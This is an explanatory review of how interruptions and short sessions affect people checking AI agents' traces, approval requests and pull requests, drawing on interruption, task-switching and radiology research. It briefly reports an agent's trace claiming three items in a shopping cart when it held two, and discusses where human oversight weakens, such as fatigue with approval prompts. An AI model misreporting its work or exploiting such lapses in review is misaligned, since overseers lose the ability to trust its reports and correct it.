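# How Interruptions and Short Work Sessions Affect Human Review of AI Agents

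## What counts as fragmented review of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent told to "fix this bug" may open a dozen files, edit three of them, run the tests, read the failures and try again while its user does something else. To count as agentic in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty widely used agents, a system had to make consequential decisions without continuous input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer, and handle under-specified instructions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 software developers, used a similar definition.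 That definition included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but excluded tools that only complete code as the developer types.

Fragmented review is checking an AI agent's work in several short or interrupted stretches instead of one continuous one. People often review this way. They start an agent, turn to other work, come back, read for a few minutes and get called away. Review here means judging whether the agent's work is right. It is one part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when something needs correcting. Whether fragmented review is worse or only slower is hard to settle, because "fragmented" and "worse" can each mean several things.

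### What a reviewer looks at

A trace is the record of an agent's steps and stated reasoning that the user can see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied the trace in Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser. Its users see the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a series of screenshots and a live view of the browser. Products differ a good deal in how much they show. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, ten of the thirty agents they studied gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six gave only summarised reasoning.

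A trace is also the agent's own account of what it did. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents at the level of the operating system, points out that such a log does not show what the programs an agent ran did. One participant in the Magentic-UI study read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

People also review an agent's finished output, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a booking. In software, this is usually a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed before joining the main code. The reviewer reads it as a "diff", which shows what changed in each file.

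An approval request is a prompt in which an agent asks a person to allow or deny an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files. In August 2026, Anthropic changed this default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An automated classifier now checks each action, and routine approval requests return only after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

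These materials go with three forms of review:

- **Watching live.** The person follows the agent as it works and stops it if it strays. A user sees the agent choose museum tickets for the wrong day, for instance, and takes over the browser.
- **Approving single actions.** The agent pauses before the payment for those tickets and waits for a yes or no.
- **Reviewing finished work.** A developer opens the diff, gets an overall impression, goes to the most important changes and then works through the smaller ones. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents run overnight and engineers find pull requests waiting in the morning.

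The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched agents live, and talked most about reviewing the work afterward. They also put effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan before the agent started, which is a form of oversight even though there is no work to review yet.

Interruptions affect each form of review differently. A person who looks away from a live run misses whatever happens meanwhile and has to reconstruct it from the trace, whereas a pull request is still there when the reviewer returns. An approval request takes seconds to answer but often interrupts other work, so it is both a review task and a source of fragmentation. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a sent message comes too late to prevent the action, however attentive the reviewer is. They add that a concise final summary can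 hide the decisive step.

People move between these forms as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article on Anthropic's usage data, reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. These interruptions stop the agent, whereas in research on fragmented work, an interruption is nearly always something that makes the person stop.

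### Four ways to break up a review

In the most familiar kind of fragmented review, an outside interruption, such as a phone call, a message or a colleague at the desk, makes the reviewer pause before finishing.

People also interrupt themselves, for example by leaving a half-read diff to check their email, and they do this about as often as others interrupt them. In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) shadowed 24 analysts, developers and managers for more than 700 hours and timed their activities to the second. About 57% of the stretches of work they recorded ended in an interruption, and workers caused 52% of those interruptions themselves. An experiment that uses only pop-up messages therefore leaves out the kind that made up about half of the interruptions in that office. Self-interruption is also harder to study, because experimenters can't assign it at random as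 they can a phone call. People may leave a task when it gets dull or difficult, in which case the tasks they leave already differ from the ones they stay with.

A review can be short without being interrupted. A review session is a stretch of checking bounded by breaks of a stated minimum length, and someone may sit down, finish a small pull request in eight minutes and get up again. Office observations by Mark and colleagues show that short stretches aren't necessarily interrupted ones, since uninterrupted stretches averaged 8 minutes 58 seconds and interrupted ones 12 minutes 40 seconds. Some of this difference probably arises because a longer stretch leaves more time for an interruption. Short sessions could even help, because people detect fewer rare targets the longer they spend on a monitoring task, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

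The fourth kind is interleaving several agents. One person runs several agents and rotates among them, often reviewing one agent's output during micro-waits, the seconds or minutes while another works. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people ran three tasks at the same time, and eight said they wanted to leave the system running, do other things and come back to review. Interleaving has features of the first three kinds: an agent's notification is an outside interruption, a glance at another tab is self-chosen, and each visit tends to be short. It differs from them because the work changes while the reviewer is away, and a running agent may be twenty steps further on when the reviewer returns.

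Any of these forms of fragmentation can cause a switch cost, which is extra time or errors just after a change of task. Returning to an unfinished review also adds a resumption lag, the delay before the first useful action. These costs come from fragmentation itself, whereas many other factors only tend to accompany it.

### Fatigue, time pressure and workload

Fatigue grows with accumulated time and effort, so a person who reviews for four hours without a pause will get tired even though the review isn't fragmented. The effects of fatigue could easily be mistaken for those of fragmentation, as an experiment commissioned by Anthropic shows. Paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reported that they blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. Habit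 or tiredness could explain the drop. The experiment isn't evidence about fragmented review because it compared early and late prompts without varying the breaks.

Time pressure means having too few minutes for the material. If phone calls take up ten minutes of an hour set aside for review, the session is both interrupted and shorter, and missed errors may come from the lost time rather than the interruptions. Workload depends on how much there is to check and how hard it is to check. Someone who supervises five agents usually has more output to read than someone who supervises one, in addition to switching between agents. Busy days combine interruptions, time pressure and heavy workload, so a simple correlation between interruptions and mistakes is weak evidence that interruptions cause the mistakes.

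Interruptions and short work sessions are hard to separate cleanly, even in a laboratory. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) asked 48 people to answer batches of twelve emails in the role of a human resources manager. In some batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions themselves, an undisturbed batch took 22.8 minutes and an interrupted one took between 20.3 and 20.6. Errors did not differ. Stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and ratings of time pressure, effort and frustration rose too. The researchers suggest that people work faster and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose.

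In this experiment, the interruptions produced the time pressure. The pressure is therefore one way an interruption could do harm, and a researcher who controlled for it would remove part of the effect. When a busy day causes both the interruptions and the pressure, the pressure is a confound and should be controlled for. The experiment also shows why speed alone is a poor measure, since interrupted people worked faster and the interruptions would look beneficial. Its error count covered typos and misspelled names in people's own emails, which are a different kind of error from overlooking a fault in someone else's work.

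### What a good review is

Signal detection theory offers a better measure. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI. In a simple case, each item under review is either faulty or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Both measures are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% without distinguishing faulty items from sound ones.

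The theory treats each item as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a certain level. That level is the decision threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the reviewer can tell the two sorts of item apart. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard definition: the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations, on the assumption that both are normal and equally wide. At d′ = 0 the reviewer is guessing. (Many papers in this tradition call d′ itself "sensitivity". The word has its medical meaning here, the share of real cases caught.)

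With H for sensitivity and F for the false alarm rate, the formulas are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The second quantity, c, expresses the threshold. A higher c means that the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging anything.

Now take three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who each check 1,000 items of which 100 are faulty.

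| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.14 | 1.78 |
| Threshold, c | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Sound items flagged | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| Correct judgements | 89.0% | 92.4% | 87.9% |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, but Ben wants more evidence before he objects. Cleo misses as many faults as Ben and raises twice as many false alarms. Her d′ is lower, which means she is worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

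Suppose Ana's figures come from quiet days, and on interrupted days her figures match Ben's. A study that counted only errors caught would report that interruptions lowered her sensitivity by 11 points, while one that counted only correct judgements would report an improvement. Both results would be accurate, but neither would show that her ability to discriminate between faulty and sound work was as good as before. If her figures on interrupted days matched Cleo's instead, the count of missed errors would be the same, but the remedy would have to be different. An instruction to flag more freely might return Ben's figures to Ana's level, but it would not improve Cleo's discrimination.

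A change of threshold can still be serious. If a missed fault means a deleted customer database, avoiding 45 false alarms doesn't justify eleven more misses. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Experiments have found shifts of this sort. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, some with an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, some with other kinds of help and some with none. Neither overall accuracy nor d′, a measure of discrimination, differed significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked alone. People given a bare recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 for those given a tool that offered evidence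 but no verdict. Twenty trials per person is weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same, and the study varied the interface, not the rhythm of work. Still, anyone who looked only at accuracy and speed would have picked the bare recommendation and missed the shift.

Review of agents fits this scheme imperfectly. One pull request can contain several faults, some more serious than others. Some are silent defects, which the visible checks do not reveal, so even the researcher may not know how many faults there are. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that their participants' idea of a correct result often changed while the agent was working. Many studies therefore report the share of errors caught but not the false alarms, and their results could come from a reviewer like Ben or one like Cleo.

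A controlled test would give two groups of reviewers the same agent output, with the same planted errors, and forty minutes each to review it. One group would work in a single block and the other in several shorter sessions, not counting the time between them. This would show whether splitting up the same amount of review time lowers error detection.

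## What is lost when a person leaves a review and comes back to it?

Splitting up a review can lower error detection only if something the reviewer had before the break is missing or weaker afterward. Much of a half-finished review exists only in the reviewer's head. Suppose an agent adds a password-reset feature to a website in a pull request that changes seven files. The specification requires each reset link to work only once. The reviewer, Mira, is tracing that requirement through the code and has cleared three files. In the fourth, she is starting to wonder whether two simultaneous requests could both use the same link when her phone rings.

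When a reviewer returns from a phone call, the diff is unchanged, but she has to remember where she was in the review. If she forgets which requirement she was tracing, she may read the remaining files only for general plausibility. If she loses track of which files she had cleared, she will reread one or skip one. If she forgets a doubt that she had neither settled nor written down, she may approve a security hole that she had almost found.

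### How a suspended goal fades

Altmann and Trafton (2002) argued in *Memory for goals* that people remember or forget a goal, meaning a mental representation of an intention to do something, as they would any other fact. They rejected an earlier model in which goals are stored in a "stack", like the one in a computer program, where an old goal is still intact when the newer goals on top of it are done. In their theory, each goal has a level of activation, which rises whenever the person brings the goal to mind and falls as time passes. When people ask themselves "what was I doing?", they recall whichever goal is most active at that moment, even if it is the wrong one.

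Mira's doubt about the reset link therefore decays while she is on the phone, and the call gives her newer goals, such as finding a date for a meeting, which may be more active than the doubt when she returns. Altmann and Trafton use the term "interference level" for the expected activation of the strongest competing goal.

Their formula for activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind (or "sampled" it), and T is the number of seconds since the goal was formed. Zero is the retrieval threshold, and a person can't recall a goal below it without help. Say Mira samples her doubt 20 times in the 60 seconds before the phone rings. Its activation is then ln(20/√60), or 0.95. She talks for 300 seconds without thinking of it once. Now n is still 20 but T is 360, so the activation is ln(20/√360), or 0.05, barely above the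 threshold.

Even this figure is too high. The formula is a short form of a longer equation that counts each sampling separately and gives less weight to older ones:

m = ln(Σ 1/√tⱼ) − ln 2

Here tⱼ is the number of seconds since sampling j, and subtracting ln 2 keeps the same zero point. Altmann and Trafton assumed evenly spaced samplings over the goal's lifetime to derive the short form, but all of Mira's fall in the first minute. With her timing, the longer equation gives roughly the same value as the short form when the phone rings, but about −0.6 when she hangs up. Her doubt falls below the threshold a little over a minute into the call.

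These numbers aren't a forecast for real reviewers, because twenty samplings is an arbitrary figure and Altmann and Trafton tested the theory on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where people move disks between pegs, forming a new goal about every seven seconds. The shape of the curve is more useful than its exact height. Activation falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and it rises again whenever Mira thinks of her doubt during the call.

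A goal that has fallen below the threshold can still come back if the person meets a cue, meaning something in the surroundings or in their own thoughts that they associate with the goal. They must have formed that association before leaving, by attending to the cue and the goal together. The line of code Mira was looking at when the doubt occurred to her is a good cue, but the title of the pull request is a poor one because she also associates it with everything else in the review. Altmann and Trafton suggest that a person can form the association in the seconds between an alert and the interruption, such as while the phone is still ringing.

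Mira can't solve the problem by rehearsing every open question as hard as possible, because a goal she has strengthened a lot stays active after she has finished with it and interferes with the next one. For the Tower of Hanoi, Altmann and Trafton estimated that people should spend about one to two seconds strengthening each goal. With half a second, people would lose the goal before the next one arrived, and with three seconds, old goals would interfere too much with the new one.

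### Losing one's place after a few seconds

An interruption much shorter than the minute or so in this example can do damage. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a cycle of seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At each step, the students answered a different question about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, they said whether a character was underlined or italic; at N, whether the letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it; and at R, whether a character was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next, so the students had to remember their place.

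About every six steps, a box appeared in which the student had to type two or four characters before carrying on from the same point. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so the researchers could tell a sequence error (doing the wrong step) from a wrong answer to the right step.

| Average interruption | Sequence errors on the first step after it | Sequence errors on later steps |
|---|---|---|
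| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

After interruptions, the students sometimes resumed at the wrong step, but they did not give more wrong answers when they were on the right one. They also resumed with little delay. The first step took 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions, and there was no measurable delay after the shorter ones.

Decay alone can't explain this, because the shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues propose that attending to one step normally primes the next. Typing the characters moves attention elsewhere and cuts off that priming.

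An interruption could therefore make a reviewer miss faults even if she still judges the code in front of her as well as before. If Mira skips the fourth file, she will catch none of its faults, however well she can tell good code from bad. Repeating a file would only lose her time. After the 4.4-second interruptions, the students' most common sequence error was repeating the step they had just done, which is the less harmful mistake in a review.

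Mira also has more help than the students had. She can see the file names, and many review tools let her tick off the files she has read. In most earlier experiments, people resumed more slowly after an interruption but made no more errors, and Altmann and colleagues suggest that richer displays may have let them take the time to work out where they were. A diff helps Mira work out which files she has read, but it is much less help in working out which requirement she was tracing, and it doesn't record any doubts she never typed.

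### Length, difficulty and similarity

Resumption lag grows with the length of the interruption, but most of the growth comes early. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006), 20 students planned a sequence of moves to arrange coloured disks on pegs, and on some trials had to fill in a mood checklist halfway through. The next move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one. Accuracy did not reliably change, but the puzzles were easy, which left little room for a difference to show.

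*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds. Participants programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds had to leave it to track a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse. As the interruptions lengthened, the resumption lag rose from about 1.2 to about 1.8 seconds along a logarithmic curve, which began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. People also departed from their usual sequence of clicks more often when they resumed, 2% of the time after 3-second interruptions and 10% after interruptions of 38 or 58 seconds. Only eleven people contributed data, so the exact point at which the curve flattens is uncertain.

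The early rise may explain why Gillie and Broadbent found in 1989 that interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes were equally harmless to performance on a computer game. Most of the decay would already have happened by 30 seconds, and they measured performance on the whole game, which is not a sensitive way to detect a delay of a second or two. A five-minute call may therefore be little worse for Mira than a one-minute call. But Monk and colleagues draw no conclusions about absences longer than a minute, so their curve can't be used to estimate the delay for a reviewer who returns after lunch or the next morning.

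Difficulty matters even when the length is fixed. In another of their experiments, Hodgetts and Jones filled nine-second interruptions in different ways:

| What people did for nine seconds | Time to make the next move |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 1.99 seconds |
| Waited at a blank screen | 2.84 seconds |
| Four easy sums | 5.17 seconds |
| One hard sum | 6.80 seconds |

One hard sum did more harm than four easy ones, so the number of things a person does during an interruption can't fully explain the harm. *Does the Difficulty of an Interruption Affect our Ability to Resume?* (Cades, Boehm Davis and colleagues, 2007) considers the idea that difficulty matters only to the extent that it stops people rehearsing what they left. Results from Monk and colleagues fit this idea. When people had to compare each spoken letter with the one before it, which leaves little capacity for rehearsal,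 every extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag before they resumed, compared with about 11 milliseconds when the screen was blank.

Hodgetts and Jones are less convinced, because their participants lost almost a second even after a blank screen, which left them free to rehearse. They suggest that a hard task may also use activation that would otherwise keep the suspended goal available. On either account, a call in which Mira has to diagnose another bug should take her longer to recover from than one she spends listening to hold music.

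The evidence on similarity is weaker. In theory, an interruption that resembles the main task should be worse because the same cues then belong to both tasks. If Mira breaks off to look at another agent's changes to the same program, the same file names will remind her of both reviews. But when Altmann and colleagues had some students type the same letters during the interruption that served as answers in the main task, and others type digits, the two groups made sequence errors at similar rates. Typing four characters is much simpler than reviewing code, so this result doesn't settle whether similarity matters for someone who moves between two related diffs.

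### Changing from one kind of task to another

Some of the loss from an interruption might come from changing tasks, even if the person left nothing unfinished. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, isolated this switch cost by showing people a pair of characters and having them classify either the digit as odd or even or the letter as a consonant or vowel. In most of their experiments, the task changed on every second trial, so people could predict the change, but they were still slower just after it. Allowing up to 0.6 seconds of preparation reduced the switch cost, but a large part remained even with 1.2 seconds, though only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can make part of the adjustment in advance, and that the rest happens only when material for the new task appears. The switch cost was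 also higher when the display included a character that belonged to the other task, which gives some support to the idea that similar material interferes.

A mixing cost is broader, because it is the extra time people need throughout a stretch of work that combines two tasks, compared with a stretch of only one. In 1927, Jersild measured it by having people add 6 to one number and subtract 3 from the next, then comparing their times with those for lists that needed only one operation. Rogers and Monsell objected that this slowness might come from keeping two sets of rules in mind rather than from switching between them, so they compared switches with repetitions inside the same mixed sequence. For a reviewer, a mixing cost would mean working more slowly even when nothing interrupts her, because she has to stay ready for something else.

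The switch cost is one of the more dependable findings in this field. *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010), reports that people are slower and make more errors when they switch tasks. This holds across several experimental designs, including those in which people choose when to switch, so the switch cost also affects people who interrupt themselves. The review also describes a restart cost, which is a slowdown after a fresh instruction even when the instruction is to continue with the same task.

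But these effects were measured on decisions that take about a second, and five of them would add little to an hour of reading code. Hodgetts and Jones tested whether switching tasks could explain the delay an interruption causes. They gave people the same sums either in the middle of a disk puzzle or between two puzzles. Sums in the middle of a puzzle delayed the next move, and hard sums delayed it more than easy ones. Sums between puzzles made no significant difference to how long people took to plan the next puzzle. Most of the delay therefore came from suspending a plan partway through. A call should disrupt Mira much less between two pull requests than when she is halfway through tracing a requirement.

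### Half-finished thoughts

When the phone rang, Mira had in mind both an intention and something she had worked out about the code. It first checks whether a link is unused and only later marks it as used, which made her suspicious. Psychologists call an intermediate result like this a problem state. Borst and Taatgen argue that a person can have only one problem state immediately available at a time. If the phone call requires one too, Mira has to store hers in memory and retrieve it when she returns.

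With van Rijn, they tested this in 2010 by having people alternate between subtraction and typing. The easy versions required no intermediate result, while the hard versions required people to remember a borrowed digit or the word they were typing. Performance was worst when both tasks were hard, and the drop was larger than the combined effects of each task's difficulty would predict. Two further experiments supported this explanation over general mental load or competition for verbal rehearsal.

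The limit also fits the Tower of London experiment, where all of the hard sums and none of the easy ones required carrying a digit. A brief interruption may therefore be dangerous mainly when it requires the reviewer to work something out. Allowing an agent to run a harmless, familiar command might leave Mira's reasoning in place, while deciding whether an unfamiliar command is safe would displace it. However, nobody in these experiments was reading code, and a reviewer can rebuild a lost problem state from the text if she remembers there was something to rebuild.

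In 2009, Leroy used the term "attention residue" for thoughts about one task that persist into the next. When Mira returns to her diff, for example, part of her mind is still on the call. In two experiments, Leroy found that people had trouble letting go of an unfinished task and did worse on the following one. People moved on more fully when they had finished the first task under time pressure; finishing it was not enough by itself.

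Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, but Altmann and Trafton note that other researchers have had difficulty replicating this. That is a reason not to assume that unfinished work always stays on people's minds, but it does not refute Leroy, who measured performance on the next task rather than memory of the last one. Hodgetts and Jones provide some independent evidence that unfinished work affects the next task. Their participants took longer over the same sums when they had a half-solved puzzle waiting than when they had just completed one. Mira may therefore be slower at whatever interrupts her review if she keeps the review in mind, though letting it go makes it harder to resume.

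### An hour in six pieces

Most of these experiments use tasks whose steps last a few seconds, whereas a reviewer builds up evidence over many minutes. Results for longer tasks are mixed. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) reports that interruptions of 30 seconds to 2 minutes significantly affected reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring, though the size of the effect differed between tasks. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, by contrast, people who were gathering information for a choice chose about as well with an interruption as without one. They seem to have remembered part of what they learned before the break and combined it with what they learned afterwards. Partial memory may be enough to pick the best of several options, but it is less likely to be enough for Mira, whose verdict could depend on one detail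 in the fourth file.

Suppose a reviewer has an hour for a pull request. In one sitting, she can spend all 60 minutes checking it. If she divides the hour into six ten-minute sessions, she has to return five times. If she needs two minutes to reorient herself each time, she loses ten minutes and has 50 left for checking.

The two-minute figure is an assumption. It is far longer than the lags in the laboratory because Mira may have to reread the specification and retrace the code as well as find her place. She would keep more than 58 minutes if each return took 20 seconds, but only 35 if each took five minutes. The time per return may also change with practice. Monk found in an earlier study that people resumed faster when interruptions were more frequent, perhaps because they had learned to rehearse.

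If Mira can add ten minutes to the end of the hour, the breaks slow her down but don't necessarily make her less accurate. If she has to stop on time, she must read faster or leave something out. The ten minutes cover only the recovery she knows she needs. If she returns to the fifth file mistakenly believing she has finished the fourth, she loses no time, but she never returns to her doubt about the reset link.

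## Do interruptions cause missed errors, or only slower checking?

In experiments on searching and diagnosis, interruptions usually slow people down, but results are mixed on whether people also miss more. *Interruption in visual search* (Cambronero-Delgadillo, Nachtnebel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 studies and described the findings as diverse and at times contradictory. In many of those studies, the interruption was only a blank screen lasting about a second. A smaller group of experiments gave people another task before letting them return, which is closer to what happened to Mira when her phone rang.

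### Slower, with no more misses

Williams and Drew (2017), in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, had 26 students without medical training search 20 chest scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of lung cancer. Each scan was a stack of 51 images to scroll through, with 2 to 11 artificial nodules, and the students could search for as long as they liked. In half of the scans, they had to stop after 30 to 60 seconds and judge whether ten equations were true or false, which took them about 38 seconds.

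The students searched interrupted scans for an average of 197 seconds, excluding the time spent on the equations, and uninterrupted scans for 183 seconds, a difference of 8%. They missed 1.82 nodules per interrupted scan and 1.89 per uninterrupted scan, which is no real difference, and raised hardly any false alarms in either condition. A second experiment with 27 other students had much the same result. Interrupted searches took 13% longer, and the students missed 2.24 nodules per interrupted scan and 2.26 per uninterrupted scan. One extreme participant accounted for part of the extra time, and without that person the delay fell just short of statistical significance.

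Eye tracking in the first experiment helps explain why interrupted searches took longer. Williams and Drew divided the lung into quarters and compared the last place a student looked before the equations with the first place afterwards. The two were in the same quarter only 23% of the time, no better than chance. During ordinary searching, students stayed in the same quarter from one glance to the next about 72% of the time. In the 30 seconds after the interruption, 45% of their glances fell on places they had already looked at, compared with 41% at the same point in an uninterrupted search, but the difference then disappeared. Students who revisited more places in those 30 seconds also tended to lose more time.

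So the students had lost their place and made up for it by searching some of the lung twice. Harder equations took 66 seconds instead of 41 but did not disrupt the search any further. Williams and Drew suggest that even the easy equations had stopped the students from rehearsing where they had already looked.

Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with professionals in *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*. Eighteen radiologists wearing eye-tracking glasses had 45 minutes to work through 11 cases at a workstation in a hospital reading room. Four of the cases contained findings that radiologists had missed in real practice, such as a fractured breastbone. During two of these four cases, the phone rang after about three minutes and a recorded voice asked for a quick opinion on another patient. Dealing with that patient took 2.2 minutes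 on average.

The first call slowed the radiologists. They spent 11.1 minutes on the interrupted case, not counting time spent on the other patient, and 8.8 minutes on the comparison case. They got 44% of the interrupted cases and 61% of the comparison cases right, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second call had no effect on time (7.0 minutes against 7.1), and accuracy was slightly higher with the call.

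The most worrying result involved a fractured breastbone. Only one of the eight radiologists who took a call during that case reported the fracture, compared with six of the ten who took no call. Five of the eight never looked near the breastbone, compared with two of the ten. Drew and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact and warn against reading much into it, but it is what one would expect if people sometimes returned from a call believing they had already checked something.

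The glasses also showed that in the 30 seconds after a call, radiologists looked more at the screen with their dictated report and less at the medical images. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where a research assistant interrupted 16 radiologists to have them fill in a short paper form. That interruption caused no measurable delay, and the cases contained nothing important to find, so the experiment could not test accuracy. Drew and colleagues think the radiologists used their dictation as a reminder of what they had covered. That is sensible, but if the total time stays the same, it leaves less time for the images. Someone reviewing an agent's pull request could similarly spend time after an interruption rereading her own comments or the agent's summary instead of the code.

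Research on diagnosis from written notes found similar results. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident read short descriptions of real patients and typed the most likely diagnosis. Only one of the two groups was interrupted.

| Residents | Interruption | Diagnostic score: interrupted, uninterrupted | Seconds per case: interrupted, uninterrupted |
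|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | A word puzzle or anagram, in every other case | 0.88, 0.91 (out of 2) | 388, 319 |
| 78 | A colleague's question about another patient | 0.95, 0.94 (out of 2) | 699, 505 |
| 30 | The same questions, plus time pressure on both groups | 0.42, 0.37 (out of 1) | 98, 82 |

The interrupted group was slower in all three experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second. That difference is hard to interpret because Alajaji and colleagues do not state whether they subtracted the time residents spent answering the questions. Accuracy did not differ in any of the three. Alajaji and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Monteiro and colleagues in which diagnosis was slower with interruptions but no less accurate.

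The second experiment tested memory more strictly than the first, in which residents saw the whole case again after the puzzle. This time the question came between the patient's history and the test results, and residents could not turn back. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that residents may have coped because they had already formed a provisional diagnosis from the history. An early impression helps when all the evidence points to one disease, but it helps Mira less because a pull request can look sound in every respect except one.

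### Experiments in which people missed more

The nodules in the chest scans looked much alike, so the students were unlikely to forget what they were looking for. *The performance costs of interruption during visual search* (Alonso, Lavelle and Drew, 2021) tested whether this had protected them from the effects of interruption. In the study, 62 people recruited online searched for one everyday object in a display of 150. Half of them saw a picture of a new target for one second before each search, and the other half looked for the same object throughout. In a tenth of the 300 searches, a red screen covered the display almost immediately, and people had to type a string of random characters, which took about 20 seconds.

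| | Correct: uninterrupted | Correct: interrupted | Search time: uninterrupted | Search time: interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target each time | 86.5% | 78.7% | 7.9 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Same target throughout | 93.4% | 93.9% | 7.0 seconds | 7.7 seconds |

Interruptions slowed both groups, but only people with a changing target became less accurate. Alonso and colleagues argue that a new target has to stay in working memory, where the typing task can displace it, while a familiar one is stored in long-term memory and so is protected. They acknowledge that people who look for the same thing hundreds of times may instead form a sharper picture of it, which is harder to disrupt.

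Under both accounts, a reviewer who checks every pull request from an agent for passwords left in the code should recover well from an interruption, because the target is always the same. Mira should recover less well, because her target, the rule that each reset link works only once, is new to this pull request. Unlike the people in the experiment, who could not look at the target again, she can reopen the specification, but only if she remembers that there was something in it to check.

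Brief interruptions made people both slower and more likely to miss a target in *A global and local perspective of interruption frequency* (Radović, Rieger and Manzey, 2022). In the experiment, 150 people had to decide whether a letter E was hidden among Fs, against a grainy background with the visual texture of a mammogram. In some searches, people first had to classify three numbers as odd or even, which took less than three seconds in all. This interruption added almost a second to searches that normally took 2.2 seconds, and lowered detection of the E by 5 percentage points. When there was no E, people were right slightly more often after an interruption, by 1.2 points.

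This looks more like a change of decision threshold than a loss of skill. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 2.7 without an interruption and 2.6 with one, so people could tell the two kinds of display apart almost as well as before. The threshold, c, rose from about 0.30 to 0.46, which means people became more willing to answer that nothing was there. This is the difference between Ana and Ben. Radović and colleagues suggest that people gave up sooner after they returned because they remembered having searched for a while, even though the earlier search was of little use to them by then.

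Wynn and colleagues found the same tendency in radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Further evidence suggests interruptions to radiology reporting rooms are detrimental*. Eleven residents and 12 fully trained radiologists read 30 chest X-rays: ten normal, ten with an obvious collapsed lung and ten with a subtle one. When interrupted, they took longer and were more accurate on the normal X-rays but less accurate on the subtle cases. Reviewers would produce this pattern if interruptions made them more inclined to approve whatever they were reading.

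Interruptions can also make people flag more cases instead of approving them. Health Imaging's *Interruptions during mammogram reading increase inaccuracies, radiologist burnout* describes a Duke University study in which nine breast specialists read 150 mammograms, 25 of which showed subtle cancers. In sessions with interruptions, the specialists recalled more patients for further tests (35.4% instead of 31.4%), and their accuracy fell from 73.6% to 69.5%. Their reading times did not differ significantly.

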